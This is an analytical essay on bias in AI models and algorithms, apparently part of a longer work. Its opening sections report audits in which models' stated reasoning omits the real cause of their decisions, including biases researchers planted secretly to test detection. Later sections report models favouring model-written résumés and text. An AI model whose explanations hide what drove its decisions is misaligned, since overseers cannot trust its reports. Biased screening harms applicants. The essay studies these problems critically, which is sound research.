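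That last figure is weaker evidence of an unstated bias than it seems. The reported significance level implies about 350 flipped pairs, roughly 220 in favor of the minority religion and 130 against. The researchers ran Claude at a setting that makes its answers vary, so many decisions would have flipped by chance, and we wouldn't expect Claude to cite religion in those. If chance flipped about 130 pairs in each direction, religion accounts for only the remaining 90 or so. Claude cited religion in about 43 of the 350. If those 43 were all among the 90, it cited religion in nearly half of the decisions that religion changed.

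The bias is well supported, because chance can't explain such a large imbalance. It is much less certain how often Claude's reasoning leaves out the real cause of a decision. Running each version several times would help separate the decisions that religion changed from those that would have varied anyway.

### What the search can miss

o3 was instructed to consider what might influence a "malicious or biased human" and to pay special attention to protected attributes. A search that starts from human prejudice will mostly find biases that resemble it, so the 46 familiar results don't show that models lack stranger biases. o3 also proposes features of single applications, so it could not have found the preference for the first-listed candidate, and it would have had no reason to propose the preference for the letter A in surveys.

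Arcuschin and colleagues tested their method by secretly instructing Gemma 3 27B to be biased. The search detected 34 of 40 secret biases, and it correctly discarded all 40 that the researchers had told the model to state openly. This is good evidence that the method can detect a bias once somebody has thought of it. But the researchers took the planted features from the method's own earlier proposals, so the test gives little indication of how many other biases the method would miss.

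The proposing model also names the features, and features with nearly identical names can give different results. The hiring results include six versions of gender, with edits that changed pronouns, changed "Neil" to "Neila", or added "male" before a job title. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, one version counted as an unstated bias of 2.9 points, while the researchers discarded two others because the model had cited gender. Whether Gemini's gender bias is "unverbalized" therefore depends on how the edits signaled gender.

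A feature's absence from the results is also only weak evidence that a model ignores it. In five repeated searches of Gemma 3 12B's loan decisions, a gender bias appeared every time, but a bias towards ethnic minorities appeared only twice. In another check, the researchers had new pairs written for nine hiring features. Gemma's preference for people willing to relocate averaged 2.8 points, compared with 2.2 for its preference for Black applicants, though only the latter had counted as a bias in the main search.

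Arcuschin and colleagues probably tend to overestimate the size of the biases they find, because a feature is more likely to pass their strict tests when chance has exaggerated its effect. They describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because the tests exclude borderline results, but that reasoning only supports a lower bound on the number of biases.

### Spanish, grammar and formality

A model could favor an applicant who speaks fluent Spanish because it values language skills or because it takes Spanish as a sign of Hispanic background. To separate these explanations, Arcuschin and colleagues added different languages to résumés and tested four other models on 200 pairs each. The table shows the change in acceptance rate in percentage points.

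| Model | Spanish | Mandarin | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +4.5 | +1.5 | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +3.5 | +2.5 | +1.5 | −2.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +5.0 | +5.5 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +4.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 | +1.0 |

They conclude that the preference probably has an ethnic or cultural component, but warn that the samples are small and that none of these results passed the full procedure. The pattern is evidence against a general preference for language skills, but Spanish is also more useful than French or German in many American workplaces, even if the advertisement doesn't ask for it. Adding Spanish to résumés with Hispanic and non-Hispanic names would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that uses Spanish only as a sign of ethnicity should respond less to it when the name already suggests that the applicant is Hispanic.

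The result for English has a more obvious counterpart in human prejudice. The edits filled some applications with grammatical errors, which a reader might associate with recent migrants or people with little schooling. Grammar has no obvious bearing on whether a borrower can repay a loan, so a lender that used such a model could disadvantage these groups without asking applicants about migration or schooling.

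Writing formality is harder to interpret. In one example, the casual applicant wrote of being "pretty good about handling my money" and wanting a vacation to "have some great times", while the formal applicant wrote of "diligently managing my finances" and wanting a vacation with family. Gemma 3 27B rejected the casual applicant and approved the formal one. Besides changing the tone, the edit added a family and made the trip sound less self-indulgent, so tone may not have caused the whole difference. This pair came from a feature that had passed the quality check.

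If tone did cause some of it, the bias is new to audits of AI, though people often judge strangers by how they write. Tone may also be a proxy for class, since people with more education have usually had more practice at formal writing. Migration is a less likely explanation, because the casual version is in a native speaker's idiomatic English. The dialect results show that models can judge writers harshly for language that departs from a formal standard, so the two findings may overlap.

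Formality could be a proxy for class in two senses. It is a proxy in its effects if working-class applicants write less formally and are therefore denied loans more often, which researchers could check with real applications. It is a proxy inside the model if the model infers class from the tone and uses that inference. Researchers could test this much as Karvonen and Marks tested for race, by finding an internal direction for class, neutralizing it and checking whether the preference for formal writing shrinks. Arcuschin and colleagues ran neither test, so "bias towards formal writing" is the safest name. The bias also seems limited in scope, since formality had no significant effect when they tested it in hiring.

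### A preference for model-written text

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models favor items described by other language models. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write alternatives. The same five models then chose between the human-written and model-written descriptions of each item, seeing each pair in both orders. Human research assistants also chose between such descriptions, without knowing which were written by models. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the model-written text.

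| Item | Writer | Chosen by people (%) | Chosen by models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36 | 89 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61 | 78 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58 | 70 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29 | 66 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49 | 60 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57 | 56 |

The comparison with people matters because model-written descriptions might be better. For products, people and models disagreed so much that quality is an unlikely explanation. The evidence for papers and films is weaker, because only six people judged each type of item and the gaps are smaller. The film summaries are also a poor test of style, because the models wrote theirs from only a title and year and may have included different facts.

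Żatuchin (2026) reanalyzed these results in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* and found no clear sign that each model recognizes and favors its own writing. For products, models chose their own text over the human text 78.8 percent of the time, and chose other models' text over it 77.5 percent of the time. Across all three types of item, a model's own text had an advantage of 1.9 percentage points over other models' text, small enough to be due to chance. The analysis would almost certainly have detected an advantage of 5 points. Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the answer, as the head of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the analysis uses public data that others can check.

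The preference also appears in hiring. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had seven models produce their own versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots became common. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people with human-written résumés. Telling the model to ignore a résumé's origin, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the preference by 17 to 63 percent.

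Xu and colleagues call this self-preference, but the name fits only some of their results. DeepSeek-V3 favored its own résumés over those from other models, whereas GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no consistent preference for their own. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that applications written by some models have an advantage regardless of the candidate's quality, so an applicant's choice of chatbot may also affect their chances.

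Researchers have borrowed several human terms for these preferences. Laurito and colleagues write of "antihuman" bias and discrimination against humans as a class. But the models respond to the text, so a person who has a chatbot write the description gets the same advantage as a machine would. The preference disadvantages people who write for themselves, including those who can't afford a good model. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) uses a different test, which varies how much job applicants appear to trust AI while holding their merits constant. Nepotism means favoring relatives, so favoring people whose opinions one likes would be a closer human comparison.

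In-group favoritism, people's tendency to favor members of their own group, is the nearest human counterpart to the preference for model-written text. But it would require models to treat other models as their group, which these experiments don't show. Familiarity is a simpler explanation. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models give higher scores to text they find more predictable, whoever wrote it. The name "bias towards model-written text" describes the finding and fits either explanation.

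Even this bias may not be entirely new. Laurito and colleagues note that human writing sometimes contains signs of class, race or nationality that model-written text lacks. Chatbots usually write correct and fairly formal English, which some models also favored in loan applications. Researchers could repeat the experiment after correcting the grammar and tone of the human descriptions and changing nothing else. If the preference disappeared, it would be a bias against people who write informally or make mistakes, which human readers also have.

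## What it claims to call a model racist or sexist

People who call a model racist can mean at least four things. They may mean that its output changes when a person's race, or a sign of it, changes. They may mean that the bias disadvantages members of a racial group. They may mean that the bias comes from human racism, for instance through the records the model learned from. Or they may mean that the model has something like a racist attitude. Calling a model sexist can mean the same four things about sex. None of these claims implies the others, and in much of the argument about whether machines can be racist, one side is defending one claim while the other is denying a different one.

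### Alphabetical order in Toronto

Stinson describes a case simple enough to test all four. In the 2020–21 school year, school boards in the Toronto area sorted online pupils into virtual classes by surname. The boards were slow to hire teachers, and the classes at the end of the alphabet got teachers last. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, the great majority of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons to start.

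Those pupils clearly lost something, but how unevenly the loss fell depends on the measure. Stinson calculated from 2000 US census data that 6.8 percent of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75 percent of white people. If Toronto's names followed the same pattern and all three letters were delayed, Asian pupils would have been nine times as likely as white pupils to start late. But 93.2 percent of Asian pupils would still have started on time, compared with 99.25 percent of white pupils, a ratio of 0.94 that would easily pass the four-fifths rule.

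The trigger was the first letter of a surname. One of the most common Chinese surnames is spelled Zhang in mainland China and usually Cheung in Hong Kong, so a Cheung started with the Cs while a Zimmerman waited with the Zhangs. A paired test that replaced Zhang with Smith would have found a bias against Chinese names, but one that replaced Cheung with Smith would not. Nobody devised alphabetical order to hold back Chinese families, and an alphabetical list has no attitudes. Only the claim about harm is true here, so Stinson can say that the boards' rule arguably led to racial discrimination while admitting that calling alphabetical order racist sounds ridiculous.

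The harm also depended on the teacher shortage. Stinson once supervised a mathematics exam where the last room held about 80 students with surnames beginning with Z, all but one of them Asian. That room had the same desks, lighting and paper as the others, so sorting students by surname did no harm.

### Can a formula be racist?

Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Washington, thinks it is a mistake to call algorithms racist. In *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (The Spectator, 2020), he accepts that data and data scientists can be biased, but argues that a learning algorithm is a mathematical formula, no more capable of racism than y = ax + b. On this view, replacing prejudiced people with formulas should reduce discrimination, and "debiasing" a formula means adding a bias in favor of chosen groups. A credit-scoring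 program "debiased" in this way might reject better-qualified applicants so that it accepts equal numbers of men and women.

Domingos is right that formulas don't have attitudes. But a formula used to screen applicants has numbers in place of a and b, and those numbers can make it discriminate. The admissions program at St George's was close to such a formula, with x standing for a non-European name and a as high as 15. Domingos's argument defends the procedure that fits the numbers, but not the fitted model that makes decisions about people.

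Even a formula with innocent numbers can pass on a bias in what it receives, as the blog post *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms* (2020) points out. Suppose a test understates the ability t of one group's members by d points, so that x = t − d for them. Then

ax + b = at + b − ad

and a formula that treats every score alike marks the group down by ad.

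Another blog post, *Let that be your last battlefield*, calls the assumption that algorithms will be biased in the way people are "anthropomorphic nonsense", and argues that an algorithm with sufficiently informative inputs will correct a bias in those inputs. If d is 10 and the records show how people later performed, a program can detect that members of the group who score 60 do as well as others who score 70, and add the 10 points back, whereas many human selectors never check. But the program can do this only if it has people's group membership, or a good proxy for it, and developers often remove that information to make a system fair. The records of later performance must also be accurate. The hospital score that predicted cost didn't meet this condition, because spending on Black patients was too low for their needs. The remedy was to predict illness as well as cost, which also served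 the program's purpose better, so making a system fairer doesn't always make it worse at its job.

### The mirror

A popular middle position is that models are biased because people are, and that the blame belongs to the data, as Yann LeCun said about the Obama photograph. This is a claim about where the bias comes from.

Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, gives the strongest form of the argument that bias comes from a language model's basic design. Three statements about nurses illustrate it. A nurse is a kind of healthcare worker, by definition. A nurse is likely to wear blue at work, which happens to be true and is harmless to rely on. A nurse is also likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, which is true because most nurses are women, but a guest at a party shouldn't assume that the woman in the dress is a nurse and the man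 in the suit is not. All three facts appear in text as the same kind of pattern, and a model that learns only to predict text has no way to tell them apart. Resnik concludes that harmful biases are an inevitable result of the design and that later training can only partly reduce them.

Deery and Bailey (2022), in *The Bias Dilemma*, are less worried about models that mirror human bias. A model that reproduces how people really use words can be descriptively right, even though acting on its associations would be wrong. They compare it to an audio recording of a boss making sexist remarks, which is accurate and would be useless as evidence if the recorder had cleaned it up. They also imagine a camera, the iBlur, that blurs anything immoral and so hides the face of a man robbing a shop. Removing the bias from a model loses information that may be ethically useful, but leaving it in risks spreading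 the bias. They generally prefer to leave the model alone and control its outputs, as orchestras do when musicians audition behind a screen.

Comparing a word embedding to a recording gives good reason to doubt that it has a sexist attitude. The comparison is less helpful once a model is used to choose people, because a recording doesn't select anyone. The comparison to a mirror also explains only some of what auditors have found. Most recent chatbots slightly favor Black-sounding names, the opposite of what American employers do, and in the Toma City game models sorted people from villages that nobody had ever written about. Resnik could reply that post-training hides the original associations without removing them, and the dialect experiments support that for some models. But the pre-trained models in Wang and colleagues' study had no bias against Black candidates on average, so post-training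 had no such bias to hide. Deery and Bailey also mention a worry that the text reflects society inaccurately, because marginalized people write less of it.

### Where a bias lies and who is responsible

Stinson rejects both Domingos's view and the mirror metaphor, arguing that algorithms themselves can be biased. The argument depends on what "algorithm" means. If an algorithm is pure mathematics, Domingos is obviously right, and if it is an entire automated system with its users and institutions, he is obviously wrong. Stinson uses an intermediate sense, also common in computer science, in which an algorithm is a set of rules for a particular task. Alphabetical order, for example, is a fair rule for forming queues at a conference desk but an unfair one for handing out something scarce. The usual advice to fix the data would not help in the Toronto case, because the unfairness comes from ordering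 the children by surname, not from errors in the data.

The same thing happens without any social history in k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It places k centers so that the total squared distance from each point to its nearest center is as small as possible. Suppose it is used to place two clinics on a road where 100 people live at kilometer 0, another 100 at kilometer 10, and two at kilometer 25. Placing one clinic at kilometer 5 for the 200 people and the other at kilometer 25 for the remote pair gives a total of 200 × 5², or 5,000. Placing them at kilometer 0 and at about kilometer 10.3 gives about 441. The algorithm therefore picks the second plan, and the remote pair have to travel nearly 15 kilometers.

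Nothing is wrong with the data in this example. Mehrdad Ghadiri and colleagues, whose work Stinson cites, changed the result in cases like this by having the algorithm minimize the average cost for whichever group is worst off. Many planners would still defend the original plan, because the alternative makes 200 people travel 5 kilometers for the sake of two. Better data would not settle the choice between the plans, because it depends on whose distance counts.

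Britain's 2020 exam grades are a less clear-cut example. After the pandemic forced Britain to cancel A-level exams, an algorithm adjusted the grades that teachers had given. Private school pupils tended to gain, while pupils at state schools in poor areas tended to lose. Stinson blames the model, which tied pupils' grades too closely to their school's past results. If no one at a school had ever earned the top grade, no pupil there could receive it, however good they were. The data on past results were accurate, but using them to limit a pupil's grade was unfair to that pupil.

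Finding where a bias lies doesn't settle who is to blame for it. Someone may have gathered a lopsided dataset carelessly or with great care, and programmers with good intentions can build a biased model. Following the philosopher Heather Douglas, Stinson distinguishes recklessness, knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, from negligence, failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed. It's hard to say whether the Toronto boards were negligent, because it's unclear whether an official making class lists during a pandemic should have thought about the ethnic distribution of the letter Z.

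### Bias with no stereotype inside

In *Algorithmic Bias: On the Implicit Biases of Social Technology* (2020), Gabbrielle Johnson argues that a model or a person can be racist without following a racist rule. She uses a simple learning method called nearest neighbors as an example. To decide whether an object is a ski or a snowboard, the program measures its length and width, finds the five most similar objects it has already seen, and chooses the label that most of them have.

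The same program could use age to predict who is good with computers. If most of the older people in its examples were bad with computers, it will label the next older person as bad with computers too. The code contains a distance calculation and a vote. It doesn't contain the sentence "old people are bad with computers", but the program behaves as if it did. Johnson calls such a bias "truly implicit". "Implicit" here means that the stereotype isn't stored anywhere, whereas the psychological sense in dispute over chatbots concerns whether anyone is aware of it.

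Removing age from the program's inputs wouldn't help much. Johnson replaces it with trust in Fox News, whose median viewer was 65, and the program still rates older people lower. This is the Proxy Problem, in which a program designed to predict well without age will use whatever correlates with age. Removing these substitutes too can make its predictions worse, because in an unequal society the best predictors of success often also indicate group membership. Johnson concludes that the problem has no purely algorithmic solution.

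People may work the same way. Johnson imagines three colleagues who each assume that Jan, who is elderly, needs help joining a video call, and all three give Jan the same condescending help. The first believes that old people are bad with computers. The second sincerely denies believing this, but has absorbed so many past encounters that Jan seems like someone who will struggle. The third has noticed only that Jan trusts Fox News.

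The example makes it harder to claim that machines can't be biased in the way people are, since a person may also lack the stereotype we attribute to them. It doesn't show that the program shares the attitude of the colleague who believes the stereotype, or that today's models are all biased in this hidden way. Karvonen and Marks found internal directions for race and gender, which suggest that some language models do represent the group, or something close to it, and use it.

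### Racism without attitudes

Another tradition holds that racism can consist in what an institution does to people, regardless of anyone's attitudes. Stokely Carmichael and Charles Hamilton popularized the term "institutional racism" in their 1967 book *Black Power*. They contrasted the bombing of a Black church in Birmingham, Alabama, with the deaths of hundreds of Black babies there each year from lack of decent food, housing and medical care. Ordinary arrangements caused the babies' deaths, without any individual attacker. On this view, a model can contribute to racism without having an attitude toward anyone.

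There is a danger of calling every gap between groups racism. The Aristotle Foundation, a Canadian think tank, makes this objection to the Ontario Human Rights Commission, which points to unequal outcomes as evidence of systemic discrimination. The foundation notes that Canadian women have outlived men for more than a century, yet few people conclude that Canada discriminates against men. This is a good reply to anyone who infers discrimination from a gap alone.

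It has much less force against the philosophers Shen-yi Liao and Bryce Huebner, who require more than a gap. As Stinson explains their account, a thing is oppressive if it is biased in the same direction as an oppressive system, that system helped produce it, and it helps keep the system going. Stinson's example is the automatic soap dispenser that fails to detect dark skin, probably because its designers gave little thought to dark-skinned users.

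The hospital score is a strong candidate for being called racist. Black patients received less help under it because the health system had spent less on them, and the missing help would have kept them sicker. But the records don't show how much of the low spending was due to racism. Toronto's class lists probably don't qualify, since no one has traced alphabetical order to anti-Chinese oppression. A chatbot that prefers Black-sounding names doesn't qualify because its bias favors the oppressed group. This account therefore gives "racist" a fairly definite meaning for a system with no attitudes, but applying it requires a causal history that audits seldom provide.

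### Does the test measure what its name claims?

"Racism" is what social scientists call a construct, something researchers can't observe directly and must infer from things they can. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that many harmful systems come from confusing a construct with its measurement. One of its examples is a model that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. A New York teacher with over 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability rarely changes that much, so the score must also have been measuring something else.

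A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures what it is named after, and Jacobs and Wallach divide this into seven aspects. Checking two of them would have revealed problems in tests of bias. Convergent validity means that a test agrees with other good tests of the same construct. GPT-4 praised Black people when a prompt named them but gave harsh adjectives to writers of African American English, so at least one of these tests measures something narrower than "racism". Discriminant validity means that a test doesn't pick up unrelated things. The word embedding test lacked it on Twitter data, where its "anti-Black" scores mostly reflected how rare Black names were in each city.

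People disagree about what racism is, and better statistics can't settle that. Someone who thinks racism is an attitude and someone who thinks it is an effect could accept every number in an audit and still disagree about whether the model is racist. Jacobs and Wallach make the same point about fairness, which they call an essentially contested construct. People who debate which formula best measures fairness are often disagreeing about values.

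Researchers should at least say which of these they mean, and many haven't. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology. Twenty-three gave a vague reason for the work or none at all. One warned of "perpetuating problematic biases in important societal contexts" without explaining what the biases were or whom they would hurt. Thirty papers were motivated by unfair distribution of things like jobs and loans, but only four of them proposed a way to measure or reduce it. The rest measured something else, such as stereotypes in word embeddings. The survey is from before the chatbot era, and several newer audits do measure decisions, but it explains why "racial bias" became the name for so many different things. Blodgett and colleagues found the term applied both to unpleasant associations with Black names, which are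 a bias in how a system represents people, and to filters that rate Black users' tweets as offensive, which are biased against the people writing.

Even a careful definition can go wrong. Resnik proposes to measure harmful bias by comparing a model's outputs with the outputs it would give if it lacked information that it ought not to use, such as race. The formula is

harmful bias = 1 / D(outputs with the information ‖ outputs without it)

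where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. But a model that ignores race gives the same outputs either way. D is then zero, and the model's harmful bias is infinite. Using D itself, without dividing 1 by it, would match what Resnik describes. The paper's main argument doesn't depend on the formula, but an auditor who used it as printed would rank the fairest models as the worst.

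### Can anyone change only a person's race?

Paired tests seem to avoid these problems by changing only the group. The US Supreme Court described the legal test for sex discrimination in similar terms in 2020, telling courts to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, doubt that sex is one thing that can be changed on its own.

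They begin with religion. Suppose a researcher wants to measure the effect of being Catholic on some outcome while holding fixed belief in the resurrection, attendance at Mass and acceptance of the Pope's authority. It's unclear what would be left. Those beliefs and practices are part of what Catholicism is, not effects of being Catholic in the way that a broken window is an effect of a thrown rock.

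Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think sex is similar. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, accepted 44 percent of men who applied to its graduate schools and 35 percent of women. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. The standard analysis treats sex as a cause of the choice of department, holds the department fixed and looks for a remaining "direct" effect. But the association of mathematics with men is part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman. Sex would mean something different in a world without that association, and it isn't obvious why we should judge Berkeley's fairness by how women would be treated there.

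They compare sex discrimination with the case of an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The officer is being irrational and unkind, but we don't have a special word for this because nothing else in life depends on earlobes. If people with attached earlobes were also steered away from mathematics and paid less, we would soon need one. On this view, sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong because of the same social facts that the standard analysis holds fixed. Kohler-Hausmann had earlier made a parallel argument about race in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, named after the comedian's sketch about going out disguised as a white man.

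In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2023), the philosopher Naftali Weinberger defends paired tests by pointing out that they change a signal of race rather than anyone's race. The auditor switches the signal from its normal value for one category to its normal value for another, and observes the decision. Similarly, a buyer's response to the label on a painting can show that authenticity affects prices, although no one can turn a forgery into an original. The signal must be one that people read as a sign of the category. For this reason, Bertrand and Mullainathan left out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately Black but which people in their survey didn't recognize as such.

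I find no way around one part of the objection, though, and its authors state it modestly.

This keeps the test usable, but the auditor still has to decide what counts as part of the signal. Suppose a résumé lists Howard University, a historically Black college, and the auditor changes the name from Jamal to Greg. Should the college change too? If it stays, the résumé now describes an unusual applicant, and the college may still suggest that he is Black. In their later article, *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that any test for discrimination rests on a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment, and complain that researchers rarely state either. They don't claim that such testing is impossible.

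In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) offer a way to state the first of these. If a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson ball, it pecked because the ball was crimson and also because the ball was red. Both explanations are true, at different levels of detail. They suggest that race is like red. It summarizes many lower-level features, such as names, appearance and schooling, and changing it means changing some of them. The summary is good if the different lower-level changes all have roughly the same effect on the outcome.

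Auditors can check whether a Black name, an explicit statement of race and membership of a Black college network all move a model's decision in the same direction and by similar amounts. If they do, it is reasonable to say that race moved it. In Törnberg's tests, a Black name made models about 3 percentage points more likely to call someone hireable, while African American English made them 31 points less likely. The average, −14, describes neither effect, so there is no single "effect of race" to report for those models, and an auditor should report the effects of names and dialect separately. Toronto's class lists fail the same check because Zhang and Cheung are equally Chinese but got different results.

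### Caste, and groups with no name

Audits usually take their categories from the society where the auditors live. Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 36 researchers and activists for *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021) and concluded that standard fairness research is centered on the West in both its choice of groups and its methods. Caste is the clearest omission. BBQ, a widely used test of stereotypes, covers nine kinds of social group, including race, religion and nationality, but not caste. An American hiring audit would count both Brahmins, at the top of the traditional hierarchy, and Dalits, at the bottom, as "Asian", so it would not detect a model favoring Brahmins over Dalits.

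Models have caste biases. In 2025 MIT Technology Review gave GPT-5 sentences to complete with one caste or another, and the model chose the stereotyped answer about three-quarters of the time. A developer that had worked hard to reduce "racism" as Americans understand it could easily have missed this.

Terms like "racist" and "sexist" can also fail because no human category describes the group affected. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), the legal scholar Sandra Wachter discusses "algorithmic groups", which software creates by sorting people according to whatever predicts the outcome. Some of these groups make sense to us, such as dog owners or sad teenagers. Others consist of people who share a pattern of clicks or mouse movements without knowing it. Discrimination law protects listed traits such as race and sex, so it mostly doesn't cover these groups. Wachter argues that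 they need protection anyway, because people can't change or contest a trait they don't know they have.

The applicants whom pymetrics's models repeatedly rejected may have been such a group, sharing a style of play that has no name. But every selection system disadvantages somebody, and a program that rejects a group for good reasons isn't discriminating against it. Wachter's cases are most persuasive when the trait has no sensible connection to the decision, or when the same trait gets people rejected everywhere.

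### Outrage, and what the words are for

The choice of name also affects how angry people get. In *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (2023), Yochanan Bigman and colleagues ran eight studies in which participants read about sex discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, mainly because they didn't think the algorithm had a prejudiced motive. They were also less inclined to hold the company responsible.

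They were right about the motive, but that doesn't mean the company deserves less blame. A woman rejected by a biased program loses the job just as she would if a sexist manager had rejected her, and a company that automates its hiring can affect far more women than one manager can. The result also suggests why an institution might like to blame its software. Stinson recalls that Stanford's hospital included senior staff who saw no patients in its first round of vaccinations but left out resident doctors who were treating covid patients, and that its leaders then blamed "the algorithm".

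The best argument for calling a model racist or sexist is that people immediately understand who is being harmed and that it matters. These words also connect the harm to a history that "demographic differential" leaves out. If people respond weakly to discrimination when there is no one to blame, neutral language will weaken their response further.

Calling a model racist or sexist suggests that it has an attitude, which can mislead people. When we learn that a person is racist, we expect it to show elsewhere, in how they talk, hire and vote. That inference often fails for models, since one that marks down African American English may still favor Black names. The words can also lead people to the wrong remedy, such as trying to remove race from a hospital score that never used it. And developers who look only for racism and sexism will miss other biases, such as a preference for the first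 résumé in the pile.

"Discrimination" avoids most of this. It is a serious accusation that a group is treated worse, and it doesn't require an attitude. The word works best when the writer names the group and what triggers the worse treatment, as in "discriminates against Black patients by predicting cost" or "discriminates against writers of African American English". A headline writer will probably cut these phrases because they are longer than "racist", but they help a patient or applicant understand what happened to them and a developer see where to start.

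"Racist" and "sexist" can then still describe people, the institutions they run, and what either does with software. At St George's, the words applied to the selectors whose decisions the program copied. In Toronto, they may not have applied to anyone in 2020. But a school board that knew about the delay and used the same alphabetical lists during the next teacher shortage would be reckless, and the families at the end of the list could fairly ask why their children's lost weeks mattered so little.
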